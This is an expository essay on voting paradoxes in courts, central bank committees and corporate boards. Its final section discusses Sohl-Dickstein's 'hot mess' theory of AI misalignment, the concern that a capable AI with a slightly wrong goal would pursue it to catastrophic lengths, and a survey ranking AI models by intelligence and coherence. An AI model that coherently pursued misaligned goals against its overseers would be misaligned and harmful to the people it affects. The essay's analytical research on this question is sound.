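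The legal philosopher Richard Ekins replies that adding up individual intentions is the wrong method. New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* describes Ekins's alternative, in which a legislature can act intentionally as a group. Its members share a procedure for making law and use it to adopt a particular plan, even if they support the plan for different reasons. On this view, the House's intention in adopting Powell's amendment was to deny funds to states that defied the Court, whatever its supporters hoped would happen to the bill.

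Nourse's *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* takes a similar position without looking for a group mind. It argues that groups such as Congress make decisions, and that their intent is the meaning of those decisions in context. *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* adds that a reader needs to know Congress's rules, and that later decisions about a text override earlier ones. For example, the House voted for the Wilmot Proviso in 1847, but Congress finally passed the law without it, so those votes are little help in interpreting the law.

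These replies succeed for a single statute. A legislature can adopt a definite plan even if its majority preferences over all possible plans form a cycle, just as Condorcet's three voters can adopt A and carry it out. But Shepsle's objection still applies when a court asks what Congress would have wanted in a case its members never considered. Answering that requires a stable set of aims behind the text, which neither a shared procedure nor the meaning of one decision supplies.

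Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Shepsle that legislative intent is a fiction but rejects the usual reason, that many people's intentions are difficult to combine. Corporations face the same difficulty, so it doesn't by itself prevent a group from having an intention. In Doerfler's view, Congress lacks a corporation's structure of delegation, through which members authorise others to settle what the group intends.

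## Records of courts and central bank boards

Appellate judges publish opinions explaining their decisions, and many central banks publish minutes and forecasts along with their interest rates. Outsiders can sometimes use these documents to detect when a majority's reasons contradict its decision. Members of Congress, by contrast, can vote for a bill without giving a reason.

### Tidewater: a law upheld on two rejected grounds

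The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. According to Quimbee's *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1805 that this power did not cover people from Washington, D.C., because the District was not a state. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 1940 that let citizens of the District and citizens of the states sue each other in federal court. The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co., Inc.* (1949) began when a District insurance company used this law to sue a Virginia company in Maryland.

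The justices considered two ways to uphold the law. They could overrule the 1805 decision and count the District as a state, or they could hold that Congress's separate power to govern the District was enough.

| | Does the District count as a state? | Is Congress's power over the District enough? | Is the law valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | Yes | No | Yes |
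| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 7–2 | No, 6–3 | Yes, 5–4 |

The Court upheld the law even though a majority of justices rejected each argument for it. Justice Frankfurter complained about this in his dissent. Every justice was consistent, but the Court would have struck down the law under premise-based voting.

The contradiction doesn't prove that the justices' majority preferences formed a cycle. Suppose Jackson's group would have accepted Rutledge's argument rather than strike down the law, and the dissenters thought Jackson's argument was the smaller mistake. Jackson's argument was then the Condorcet winner if Rutledge and Murphy would also have accepted it to save the law, but there was a cycle if they would rather have struck the law down. Justices seldom reveal their second choices, so we can't tell from the opinions whether there was a cycle.

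The legal scholar David Cohen makes this point in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) about *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), which has the same structure. A company that had left the coal business in 1965 challenged a 1992 law requiring it to pay for its former miners' health care. Five justices thought the law did not take the company's property, and eight thought it did not deny the company due process. The Court still ruled for the company, five to four.

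### Fulminante: one justice changes the procedure

Oreste Fulminante was in prison for a firearms offence when another inmate, a paid FBI informant, offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth about a rumour that he had killed a child. Fulminante confessed to murdering his stepdaughter. An Arizona jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death.

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court faced three questions: whether the confession was involuntary; if so, whether a conviction could ever stand if using such a confession had made no difference to the verdict; and whether it had made no difference in this case.

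| | Involuntary? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on own views | Actual vote on a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | Not stated | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | No, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 |

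Only four justices held views that supported a new trial. Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, so his own views supported the conviction. But he accepted the majority's finding that it was involuntary, because he wanted to give the Arizona court a clear instruction in a death penalty case. He then agreed that admitting the confession was not a harmless error, and Fulminante got a new trial.

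Kennedy in effect moved the Court from conclusion-based to premise-based voting. Rutledge alone could have done the same in *Tidewater*. If he had accepted his colleagues' view that the District was not a state, he would have had no ground for upholding the law, and the Court would have struck it down five to four. The Court normally votes on outcomes, and nothing required either justice to defer, so an observer who knew every justice's view on every question could still predict the wrong result.

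### The precedent-based paradox

Cohen noticed that a court's reasons can contradict its decision even when it faces only one issue, if a precedent governs that issue. The justices can then disagree about whether the precedent applies and about whether it is still good law. Scholars had generally assumed that such a contradiction requires at least two issues.

Cohen's main example is *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007). Taxpayers usually can't sue over how the federal government spends money. In *Flast v. Cohen* (1968), the Court made an exception for spending by Congress that allegedly breached the constitutional ban on establishing a religion. The taxpayers in *Hein* challenged conferences the executive branch had paid for from its general budget.

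| | Is *Flast* good law? | Does *Flast* cover this case? | Can the taxpayers sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alito and two others | Yes | No | No |
| Scalia and Thomas | No | Yes | No |
| Souter and three others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 7–2 | Yes, 6–3 | No, 5–4 |

Nobody had asked the Court to overrule *Flast*, and seven of the nine justices wanted to keep it. If Scalia and Thomas had treated it as settled, they would have had to let the taxpayers sue, because they thought the two cases were indistinguishable. The taxpayers would then have won six to three instead of losing.

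*Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Friedman and Weymark 2021) formalizes the paradox. Let p mean that the precedent is good law, q that it applies, and r that the Court should follow it. Legal doctrine requires r if and only if both p and q are true. A court that accepts p and q by majority vote but rejects r contradicts itself, just as it would by finding a contract and a breach but no liability. If r instead means that the taxpayers can sue, some other rule might also establish it, but p and q are still enough, so the votes in *Hein* are contradictory under either definition.

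Friedman and Weymark conclude that Cohen's paradox is a special case of the doctrinal paradox. It still deserves attention because it can arise in cases that seem to involve a single question. Cohen argues that lawyers should more often ask the Court to overrule a precedent, because persuading one justice might be enough to win even if the other eight want to keep it.

Some scholars want the Court to vote issue by issue so that its reasons and decisions agree. Cohen objects that this wouldn't work, because a vote on a single issue can hide the same conflict. In *Hein*, for example, a separate vote on whether the taxpayers could sue would have changed nothing unless the Court had also voted separately on the status and reach of *Flast*. It could do so, but the justices would first need to agree on how finely to divide each question.

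### How often it happens

Scholars had found roughly twenty voting paradoxes in the Supreme Court's history. Cohen listed eleven precedent-based cases that they had overlooked or put in the wrong category. Cohen found them by searching for decisions without a majority opinion, narrowing the list to those that mentioned overruling a precedent, and reading the ones that remained. Friedman and Weymark used a similar method for 2010 to 2018. They read nineteen decisions and found one plausible addition, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), which counts as a paradox only on one reading of Scalia's separate opinion.

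These counts probably miss some cases. A judge who finds no contract can rule for the defendant without saying whether there was a breach, so the opinions may not reveal a contradiction. Judges may also stay silent deliberately. Friedman and Weymark describe an analysis by David Post and Steven Salop of a 1989 case in which Scalia did not address one of the issues. If he had stated his likely view on it, there would have been a paradox, and his colleagues might have reconsidered the result.

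In 2021 Cohen suggested that a paradox was possible, though unlikely, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about Mississippi's ban on most abortions after fifteen weeks. Suppose four justices wanted to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, three wanted to apply it and strike down the ban, and two wanted to keep *Roe* but thought the ban was compatible with it. Majorities would have supported keeping *Roe* and the view that it ruled out the ban, but the ban would have survived by six to three. In the actual decision, five justices voted to overrule *Roe*, so the reasons and the result agreed.

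Disagreement about reasons is much more common than contradiction. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's sweeping tariffs. Fritze, in *Supreme Court conservatives were united against Biden*, describes a dispute among the conservative justices in that case over the major questions doctrine, which concerns hidden grants of power. According to The Nation (2026), the conservatives wanted to use the doctrine, but the Court struck the tariffs down on other grounds. A majority agreed that the law did not authorise the tariffs, which was enough to decide the case.

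Many cases also produce little disagreement. The Federalist Society counted 56 signed opinions in the term that ended in 2025, and more than half were unanimous or nearly so. If a case depends on two issues and all the justices are consistent and agree on the result, a paradox is impossible. For example, if no justice thinks there was both a contract and a breach, the two findings cannot both have majorities, because any two majorities share at least one member.

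### The dilemma on a central bank board

Most central banks leave interest rates to a committee. Claussen and Røisland (2010), economists at the Swedish and Norwegian central banks, showed in *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* that such a committee can face the same problem as a court. Their simplest example concerns quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. In the version in *Monetary policy committees* (Claussen and Røisland, 2015), the members agree that the bank should buy bonds if the economy needs more stimulus and buying bonds is the best way to provide it. As in the contract case, a majority can accept each condition while a majority rejects the purchases.

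Interest rates are numbers, so a yes-or-no model doesn't fully describe how a committee sets them. Suppose a board of nine agrees to follow a Taylor rule, a formula for setting the rate. When inflation is at its 2% target, the formula is

interest rate = 2 + neutral real rate + 0.5 × output gap.

The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that would neither stimulate nor slow the economy. The output gap is the difference between an economy's actual and sustainable output. Nobody can observe either directly, so the members have to estimate both.

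| | Output gap | Neutral real rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1–3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Members 4–6 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Members 7–9 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Median | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

A vote on the interest rate gives 4.5%, but the median estimates imply 4%. This happens even though each member's preferences are single-peaked on every question. Black's condition guarantees a Condorcet winner for each number taken separately, but the three winners can still be inconsistent.

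Claussen and Røisland proved that, with majority voting and single-peaked preferences, the dilemma is possible if and only if one of two conditions holds.

1. The members may disagree about two or more of the numbers that determine the decision. These can include the weights in the formula as well as the economic estimates.
2. They may disagree about only one number, but the right decision doesn't move in a single direction as that number rises.

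To illustrate the second condition, suppose three members agree that the interest rate should rise with household debt up to a point, beyond which higher rates would bankrupt too many borrowers. One member judges debt to be low and wants a rate of 3%, another judges it to be middling and wants 5%, and the third judges it to be high and wants 4%. The median judgment is that debt is middling, which implies a rate of 5%, but the median of the rates they want is 4%.

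Real boards almost certainly meet the first condition, since their members can disagree about many things. But we can infer from the theorem only that some combination of estimates would produce a contradiction, not how often such combinations occur.

### The case for voting on premises

One of Claussen and Røisland's two reasons for recommending premise-based voting is that it tends to produce better decisions in a standard model of the economy when members disagree about how the economy works. If members use a linear formula like the Taylor rule above and disagree only about the estimates they put into it, premise-based voting and voting directly on the interest rate are equally accurate on average. Voting on the rate may be better if members are overconfident about key features of the economy.

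The second reason is that a board that votes on premises can explain its decision. The board in the table can't justify a rate of 4.5% with its median estimates. It could publish the reasoning of a member who wanted 4.5%, but that member might have reached a moderate rate only because two extreme estimates cancelled each other out.

*Explaining Interest Rate Decisions when the MPC Members Believe in Different Stories* (Claussen and Røisland, 2013) measures this effect using 10,000 simulated sets of judgments. With seven members and five uncertain quantities, the typical error in the winning member's estimate was 92% as large as a randomly chosen member's, while the error in the median estimate was 46% as large. The gain would be smaller on a board whose members relied on the same forecasts and therefore made similar mistakes.

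The results above come from theory and simulation, and the boards in the examples are hypothetical. Claussen and Røisland's tentative account of how central banks work is based on observation. They describe the US Federal Reserve's committee as strongly conclusion-based, because it votes on policy and publishes no majority view on the premises. At the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank, members seem to agree on the main elements of a published report before they choose a rate. A former deputy governor of Norway's central bank described its procedure as premise-based. When members vote only on the rate, outsiders can't tell from the vote whether the members' reasons conflict with the result, so the dilemma could be common at some central banks without their knowing.

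### Chairs who almost never lose

The evidence about who wins the votes is much better. *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* (Claussen, Matsen and colleagues, 2011) collected the records of three central banks up to spring 2010.

| | Records begin | Meetings | Meetings with dissent | Votes the chair lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 1997 | 157 | 93 (59%) | 2 |
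| Bank of Japan | 1998 | 201 | 97 (48%) | 0 |
| Riksbank | 1999 | 98 | 33 (34%) | 0 |

Alan Greenspan never lost a vote in more than 18 years as chair of the Federal Reserve, and neither did Arthur Burns as chair in the 1970s. A statistical study by Henry Chappell and colleagues found that Burns's opinion counted for about as much as those of the other 18 participants combined.

Chairs typically propose a decision that the other members must accept or reject, and members are often reluctant to challenge it. A winning record therefore doesn't prove that the chair is getting what he or she wants. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, the median member wants 3.5%, and the board moves in steps of a quarter point. A majority would choose 3.25% over no change, so a chair who wants 3.25% can propose it and win, even though 3.5% would win an open vote. A chair who wants 2.5% might also propose 3.25%,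 since a lower figure might fail, and would then win without getting the rate he or she wanted.

Claussen and colleagues think one of the main benefits of a committee is that it restrains its chair. In their model, an overconfident chair gives too little weight to the staff's advice, but the need to win a vote discourages extreme proposals. The model fits the voting records, but so does a simpler explanation in which chairs listen to the discussion and propose what most members already want.

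### How courts and boards restore consistency

A court that treats precedents as binding can contradict itself on fewer questions. If every justice in *Hein* had accepted *Flast*, they could have disagreed only about whether it applied, and that answer would have decided the case. Courts without the power to overrule a precedent can't produce Cohen's paradox. But binding precedent also preserves old mistakes, and it may make the law depend on which case came first.

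A majority opinion also prevents contradictions, because the same justices endorse both its reasons and its result. But some decisions have no majority opinion, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Decisions Without a Majority* calls these fractured decisions. Since 1977, the Court has told judges in these cases to follow the narrowest grounds given by the justices who supported the result. As Cohen explains, this rule makes sense when the opinions can be ordered from narrow to broad. In *Tidewater*, however, Jackson and Rutledge each rejected the other's argument, so neither opinion was a narrower version of the other.

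Central banks can get a similar benefit from an agreed forecast. Claussen and Røisland suggest that a committee first settle the premises it wants to explain to the public. Members would then take those as given, make their own judgments about everything else and vote on the rate. A bank that instead chooses its rate first and then writes a forecast to fit it will look consistent even though it didn't use those premises to decide. If the staff prepare the forecast, they also gain influence over the decision. That may be acceptable, because Claussen and colleagues cite a study by Christina and David Romer which found that the Federal Reserve's policymakers did not improve on their staff's forecasts.

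Relying on the chair's proposal is simpler, since one person can make sure that the rate and the reasons for it agree. But the board's consistency then depends partly on the chair's views, as the court's decision in *Fulminante* depended on Kennedy's willingness to defer. If the chair is the main source of consistency, a new chair should change the board's policy noticeably, even if the other members stay, and much more than if consistency comes mainly from shared forecasts and settled rules.

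## Corporate law and organisational studies: whether hierarchy removes the paradoxes

Companies rely on their leaders even more than central banks do. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints a chief executive officer (CEO), who directs everyone else. Many corporate law scholars think this hierarchy protects companies from voting paradoxes because it leaves few questions for a large or divided group to vote on.

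### Authority instead of agreement

Arrow, whose theorem showed how hard it is to combine rankings, also wrote about how organisations avoid having to combine them. *The Limits of Organization* (1974) compares consensus with authority. Consensus works when members have much the same information and interests. When they don't, it can be more efficient for everyone to send what they know to one centre, which then decides for all of them. Arrow added that an organisation must balance the power of its decision makers against their responsibility to the people who carry out the decisions.

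The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge used Arrow's comparison to defend the authority of company directors. Shareholders, employees and creditors have different information and interests, so Bainbridge expects decisions to stall if all three groups take part.

Hayden and Bodie (2009), in *Arrow's Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise*, separate this concern about slow, quarrelsome decisions from the concern about cycles. A company can resolve a deadlock by giving the chair a casting vote, but this doesn't resolve a cycle, because the result still depends on which options the board compares and in what order.

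### One class of owners

Easterbrook and Fischel made the best-known argument about cycles in *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983). They argued that voters with dissimilar preferences can't produce a consistent system of choices, and that a firm that chooses inconsistently is "likely to self-destruct" (quoted in Hayden and Bodie). They concluded that only shareholders should vote, because shareholders all want profit and so avoid this danger.

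Henry Hansmann built a broader theory of ownership in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). A firm deals with several classes of "patrons", such as investors, workers, suppliers and customers. It can contract with each class or make that class its owners. In a passage quoted in *The ownership of firms* (2018), Hansmann argues that common ownership gives buyer and seller less incentive to exploit each other. But owners must make decisions together, which costs more when their interests differ.

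Suppose that if investors own a firm, contracts with workers cost 4 and decisions among the owners cost 1, for a total of 5. If workers own it, raising money costs 3 and decisions among workers with very different jobs cost 4, for a total of 7. If investors and workers own it together, they save the contracting costs but spend 8 on decisions. Investor ownership is cheapest. But if the workers all do similar jobs, their decisions might cost only 1, and worker ownership would be cheapest at 4. Hansmann uses this reasoning to explain why lawyers so often own their firms.

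Cycles are one of the costs Hansmann has in mind. They could make a firm change its policies repeatedly, or give great power to whoever controls the agenda. The economist Gregory Dow raised a similar concern about putting employee representatives on boards.

Hayden and Bodie reply that excluding voters because of their preferences abandons Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain, and that nobody has shown this is the right condition to give up. If excluding people who might disagree is acceptable, a company could go further and give votes only to supporters of one particular strategy.

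They also suggest that adding workers to the electorate might make cycles rarer. If shareholders and workers voted in the same election, both groups might place the candidates on the same scale, from most pro-capital to most pro-labour. They would disagree about the best candidate, but their preferences would be single-peaked. In Germany, where large companies have employee representatives on their boards, the two groups vote separately, so any conflict between them arises on the board instead.

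### How the law keeps questions off the ballot

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, gives the board the power to manage the company. Shareholders elect directors but can't normally order them to open a factory or enter a market. Jeffrey Gordon defended this rule in 1991 partly by arguing that direct votes on business decisions would produce more cycles, since shareholders would face many more options than they do in a board election.

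The directors still decide by majority, so the rule moves the aggregation problem from thousands of shareholders to perhaps ten people. A board of three could have exactly the preferences in Condorcet's table. A board can avoid voting on most questions by delegating them to the CEO.

The board also controls much of what shareholders vote on. A Delaware company's board must normally approve a merger or charter change before shareholders vote on it, and they can then only accept or reject it. Shareholders can submit their own proposals, but most are advisory. Under federal rules, someone who has held $2,000 of a company's stock for three years can submit one.

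Recent changes have strengthened the board's control. A Texas law of 2025 lets certain listed companies accept proposals only from shareholders who hold at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes. In November 2025, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission largely stopped reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot, for a season that ran into autumn 2026. With fewer proposals, a cycle among shareholders is less likely to affect policy, but it is also harder for shareholders to correct a board that ignores them.

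A controlling shareholder removes cycles more completely. Someone with more than half the votes can usually elect the whole board, so the company's choices are as consistent as that person's preferences. The law is then mainly needed to protect the other shareholders. In March 2025, Delaware relaxed this protection. Courts there no longer review the fairness of most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder if either a committee of independent directors or a majority vote of the other shareholders approves them. Courts had previously required both. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the change in 2026.

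### Shareholders who agree on profit can still cycle

People who want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it. Hayden and Bodie imagine three equal groups of shareholders in the internet company Yahoo!, all of whom want to maximise profit. The company can merge with Microsoft, or form an alliance with either Microsoft or Google.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Merge with Microsoft | Microsoft alliance | Google alliance |
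| Group 2 | Google alliance | Merge with Microsoft | Microsoft alliance |
| Group 3 | Microsoft alliance | Google alliance | Merge with Microsoft |

Group 1 expects the most from Microsoft and group 2 from Google. Group 3 fears that a close partnership would damage Yahoo!'s culture. A majority prefers the merger to the Microsoft alliance, the Microsoft alliance to the Google alliance, and the Google alliance to the merger.

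Shareholders may also want more than profit. *Voting for Socially Responsible Corporate Policies* (Meirowitz, Pi and Ringgenberg, 2023) shows that adding one social goal to profit still allows a stable choice. Suppose a company can divide $10 million between dividends and cutting pollution. Each investor wants more of both, but every dollar for one comes from the other, so investors only have to choose how much to spend on cutting pollution. If their preferences over that amount are single-peaked, the median investor's preferred amount wins.

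If the company can also spend the money on better pay, it must choose two amounts, and a stable choice generally requires the kind of balance Plott described. Meirowitz and colleagues give an example with three investors whose favourite policies are, respectively, maximum profit, environmental protection and ethical treatment of workers. The investors' rankings form the same cycle as Condorcet's.

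Investors seem to disagree along more than one dimension. Montagnes, Peskowitz and Sridharan (2025) estimated investors' positions on environmental, social and governance questions from a survey. One dimension of disagreement ran from left to right, and another concerned support for socially conservative limits on managers' freedom. Large fund companies such as BlackRock and Vanguard have begun to let some investors influence how the funds vote, and Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that this could make corporate policies less stable.

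Investors can also choose companies that suit them. In the model in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Shareholder Democracy Affects Firm Differentiation in Capital Markets*, the way a company presents itself partly determines who its shareholders are. A firm that promises to put the environment first will attract people who agree. Agreement among its shareholders would then show that the firm had attracted like-minded voters rather than that voting had reconciled different views.

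Even if shareholders' preferences cycle, the company may not suffer much. Hayden and Bodie point out that board elections always produce a winner. Successive elections could still install directors with incompatible strategies, so that the company abandons one plan after another. Many companies reduce this risk by electing only a third of their directors each year.

### Sen's liberal paradox inside a firm

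Hierarchy has its own problem, which the economist Amartya Sen discovered in 1970 while studying personal freedom. Suppose a rule for group choice lets each of at least two people settle one question, such as what to read, and follows any preference that everyone shares. Sen proved that this rule must produce a cycle for some combinations of individual rankings. *Solomonic Judgment vs. Sophists, Economists and Calculators*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes the result as a conflict between minimal liberalism and the Pareto criterion.

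The political scientists Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller saw in the 1980s that the theorem also covers delegation at work. (Gary Miller is not the Miller cited in earlier sections.) A production manager who decides how to run a factory has the same kind of power as the readers in Sen's example, whatever the reason it was granted.

Suppose a firm's production division chooses between long and short runs, and its sales division chooses between standard and custom orders. The company judges production on its costs, which are lowest with long runs and standard orders. It judges sales on customer satisfaction, which is highest with short runs and custom orders. The CEO cares about profit.

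| Runs and orders | Production's ranking | Sales's ranking | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, standard | 2nd | 2nd | 10 |
| Long, standard | 1st | 4th | 9 |
| Short, custom | 4th | 1st | 9 |
| Long, custom | 3rd | 3rd | 6 |

The production division prefers long runs whatever the sales division does, and sales prefers custom orders whatever production does, so the firm ends up with both. But both divisions and the CEO would prefer short runs and standard orders. The firm therefore fails the test that a group should not choose an outcome when everyone in it prefers another available one.

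If the firm tries to follow both this unanimous preference and its division of authority, it gets a cycle, even though nobody has voted. Everyone prefers short runs with standard orders to long runs with custom orders. Production uses its authority to rank long runs with custom orders above short runs with custom orders. Sales uses its authority to rank short runs with custom orders above short runs with standard orders, which completes the cycle.

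The CEO could avoid this outcome by taking back some authority. If the CEO ordered short runs, sales would still choose custom orders, but profit would rise to 9 and no alternative would be better for everyone. If the CEO made both decisions, profit would be 10.

However, the firm delegated these decisions because the managers know things the CEO doesn't. *Horizontal dilemmas*, a chapter of Gary Miller's 1992 book *Managerial Dilemmas*, argues that no single person knows enough to plan everyone else's work. Specialists therefore gain power from their expertise, even in a firm whose chief has complete formal authority, and the chief needs them to tell the truth. This makes Sen's paradox hard to avoid in any firm large enough to need specialists.

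### Changing what the divisions want

Another chapter, *Hidden action in hierarchies*, concludes that a hierarchy can combine delegation, consistency and efficiency only by changing its members' preferences. For example, the firm could pay both divisions according to total profit. Production would then choose short runs whatever sales did, because short runs raise profit from 9 to 10 with standard orders and from 6 to 9 with custom ones. Sales would choose standard orders, which also raise profit whatever production does, and the firm would earn 10.

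This works because neither choice burdens the divisions themselves, whereas hard work does. Suppose each of two divisions can add 10 to profit by making an effort that costs it 6, and they share all profit equally. A division that makes the effort gets only 5 of the extra 10, so neither does. If both did, each would gain 10 − 6 = 4. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that sharing all of a team's output can't solve this problem when nobody can tell who was at fault.

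An owner from outside the team could promise each division a bonus of 7 if extra profit reaches 20, and nothing otherwise. Each division would gain 1 by making the effort if the other did too. But the owner would keep 6 if both succeeded and 10 if only one did. The divisions would have reason to distrust the scheme, because the owner would earn more if one of them failed.

Gary Miller finds the same difficulty in piecework, where the manager sets the rate paid per item and the worker decides how hard to work. Each controls one decision, which is enough for Sen's paradox to arise. Workers may hold back because they expect the manager to cut the rate if they produce too much, although both sides would prefer high output with the rate unchanged.

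A model by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek gives another reason to doubt that more central control is always better. In the model, division managers report to headquarters or to each other, and may distort what they report. When their divisions need to coordinate more closely, the managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. Leaving decisions to the divisions can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important.

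*Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams and found that more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.08. The relationship was more negative in teams whose members had different skills, which is consistent with Gary Miller's argument. But the overall correlation explains less than 1% of the variation in performance, which is only an indirect measure of coherence.

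### Inside eleven boardrooms

Most companies keep their board discussions private. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained the complete minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year for each company between 2007 and 2009, and recorded 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 2,459 decisions and updates. The table gives averages across the companies.

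| What happened | Share |
|---|---|
| The board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| The board wholly or partly rejected the CEO's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| The vote was not unanimous | 3.3% of decisions |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% of items |

On business questions, the boards wholly or partly rejected the CEO's proposals only 1% of the time. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its CEO negotiated with several candidates, chose one and told the board afterwards. The board voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

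Even when a board had a real choice, its members might not want to make it. In another company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about which of two sets of assumptions to use in the financial reports. The directors refused to choose and told the parties to agree among themselves. They took a position only after several months, when they had no alternative.

In 63% of meetings, the boards asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the CEO's proposal at least once. Their most important power may be replacing the CEO, which might not show up in votes. Four of the companies replaced their CEO, or were doing so, during the year studied. The board forced at least two of these departures, though they might have looked voluntary to outsiders.

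Eleven companies from one small country are a narrow sample, and the government wholly owned nine of them. Ministers appointed the directors, who received a fixed fee of about $185 to $350 per meeting, so they had less financial reason than most directors to challenge a bad proposal. But interview studies of directors at large American companies also describe boards that avoid confronting the CEO.

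### Why directors almost always agree

Directors might vote together because they share a goal and trust the CEO's judgment about how to reach it. Many items in the minutes were routine, such as approving earlier minutes or legal documents, and there is little reason to suspect hidden conflict over those.

For more contentious questions, a different explanation fits the minutes better. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors often disagreed during discussion, but those in the minority often voted with the majority. In two companies, the board thought the CEO's proposed budget was much too large. One board demanded large cuts and got a new budget. The other approved the budget after the CEO said that interfering with it would come close to a vote of no confidence, so the vote alone would suggest that the directors agreed with the proposal.

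Directors have several reasons to settle their differences before voting. A director who dissents openly may lose influence or even a seat, and some governance experts advise boards to argue freely and then vote unanimously. CEOs can also hold back proposals they expect the board to reject. Each extra director at a meeting raised the likelihood of a split vote by about 28%. If shared goals explained all the agreement, adding another director with the same goals should have made less difference.

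So near-unanimity is weak evidence that directors have the same preferences. It is even weaker evidence that majority preferences on the board don't cycle, because votes that only compare a single proposal with doing nothing can't reveal a cycle.

There seems to be no documented cycle among the directors or shareholders of a real company. The Yahoo! cycle and the one about profit, the environment and workers are both invented. The lack of documented cases is only limited evidence that cycles don't occur, because researchers can't observe the relevant preferences. Barry, Pinnington and Zhao (2025), in *Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting*, explain why even public voting records don't reveal them clearly. Two funds may vote the same way because they want the same thing, because they have seen the same public information, or because each takes account of what the other's vote implies.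 There is not yet direct evidence that cycles would destroy companies or that companies never have them.

### Whose goal does the firm pursue?

If directors usually accept the only proposal they see, the consistency of a company's decisions comes largely from the CEO. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that choosing the CEO is the board's major decision and that the CEO then makes the firm's other major decisions. A single decision maker can avoid cycles, but the firm's goal then depends on who holds the job. In the Israeli government's companies, the median CEO lasted about three years. A firm could therefore look consistent in any given year and still reverse its plans each time it changed CEOs.

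Shareholders limit what a CEO can pursue, but some have more influence than others. Meirowitz and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Peter DeMarzo in which shareholders disagree about how to maximise the firm's value. Under majority rule, the firm makes the production decisions that suit its largest shareholder. If the board controls the agenda, shareholders can no longer affect the firm's policies. *Voting on Public Goods* (2026) finds a similar inequality when shareholders vote on matters such as pollution. Because votes come with shares, the result favours wealthy shareholders' preferences and can leave citizens as a whole worse off.

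Delegation below the CEO can hide everyone's goals. In the example of the two divisions, the CEO ranks the combination of long runs and custom orders last, and each division ranks it third out of four. An observer who saw the firm repeatedly choose this combination might nevertheless conclude that the firm valued it over profit. The observer would predict the firm's behaviour correctly until someone changed the bonuses.

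## Expert ratings and AI model measurements: whether an incoherent body can still be dangerous

A company that reverses its strategy with every new CEO, or a legislature whose majorities cycle, may seem too disorganised to do much harm because it keeps undoing its own work. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made a similar argument about machines in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). Many people fear that a very capable AI system with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it to catastrophic lengths. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this fear assumes the machine would be "supercoherent", meaning much more consistent than any human or human institution.

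The usual answer is that power and coherence are separate. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people often sabotage themselves and still control the earth, including the fate of gorillas and trees. On this view, an observer needs to know how much power a body has left after some is wasted through incoherence.

### Ranking sixty creatures, machines and organisations

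Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 acquaintances whether more intelligent things are also more coherent, without telling them that this was the question. All of them had PhDs or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions such as corporations and governments. Five people ranked the resulting 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked intelligence.)

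The people ranking coherence had to consider how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour, how closely the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. On average, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group ranked it. This was true among living creatures, among AI models and among human organisations.

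The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the overall pattern was strong enough to hold despite this disagreement, but suspected the raters had understood the question differently. The raters might also have ranked clever entities as incoherent because they couldn't understand those entities' plans. That is a particular problem with companies, whose boards usually meet in private.

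The question also combined having a single simple goal with not undermining oneself. A conglomerate that runs both a bank and an airline well has no single simple goal, but it isn't undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks combining the two is largely why people rank a thermostat as more coherent than Google.

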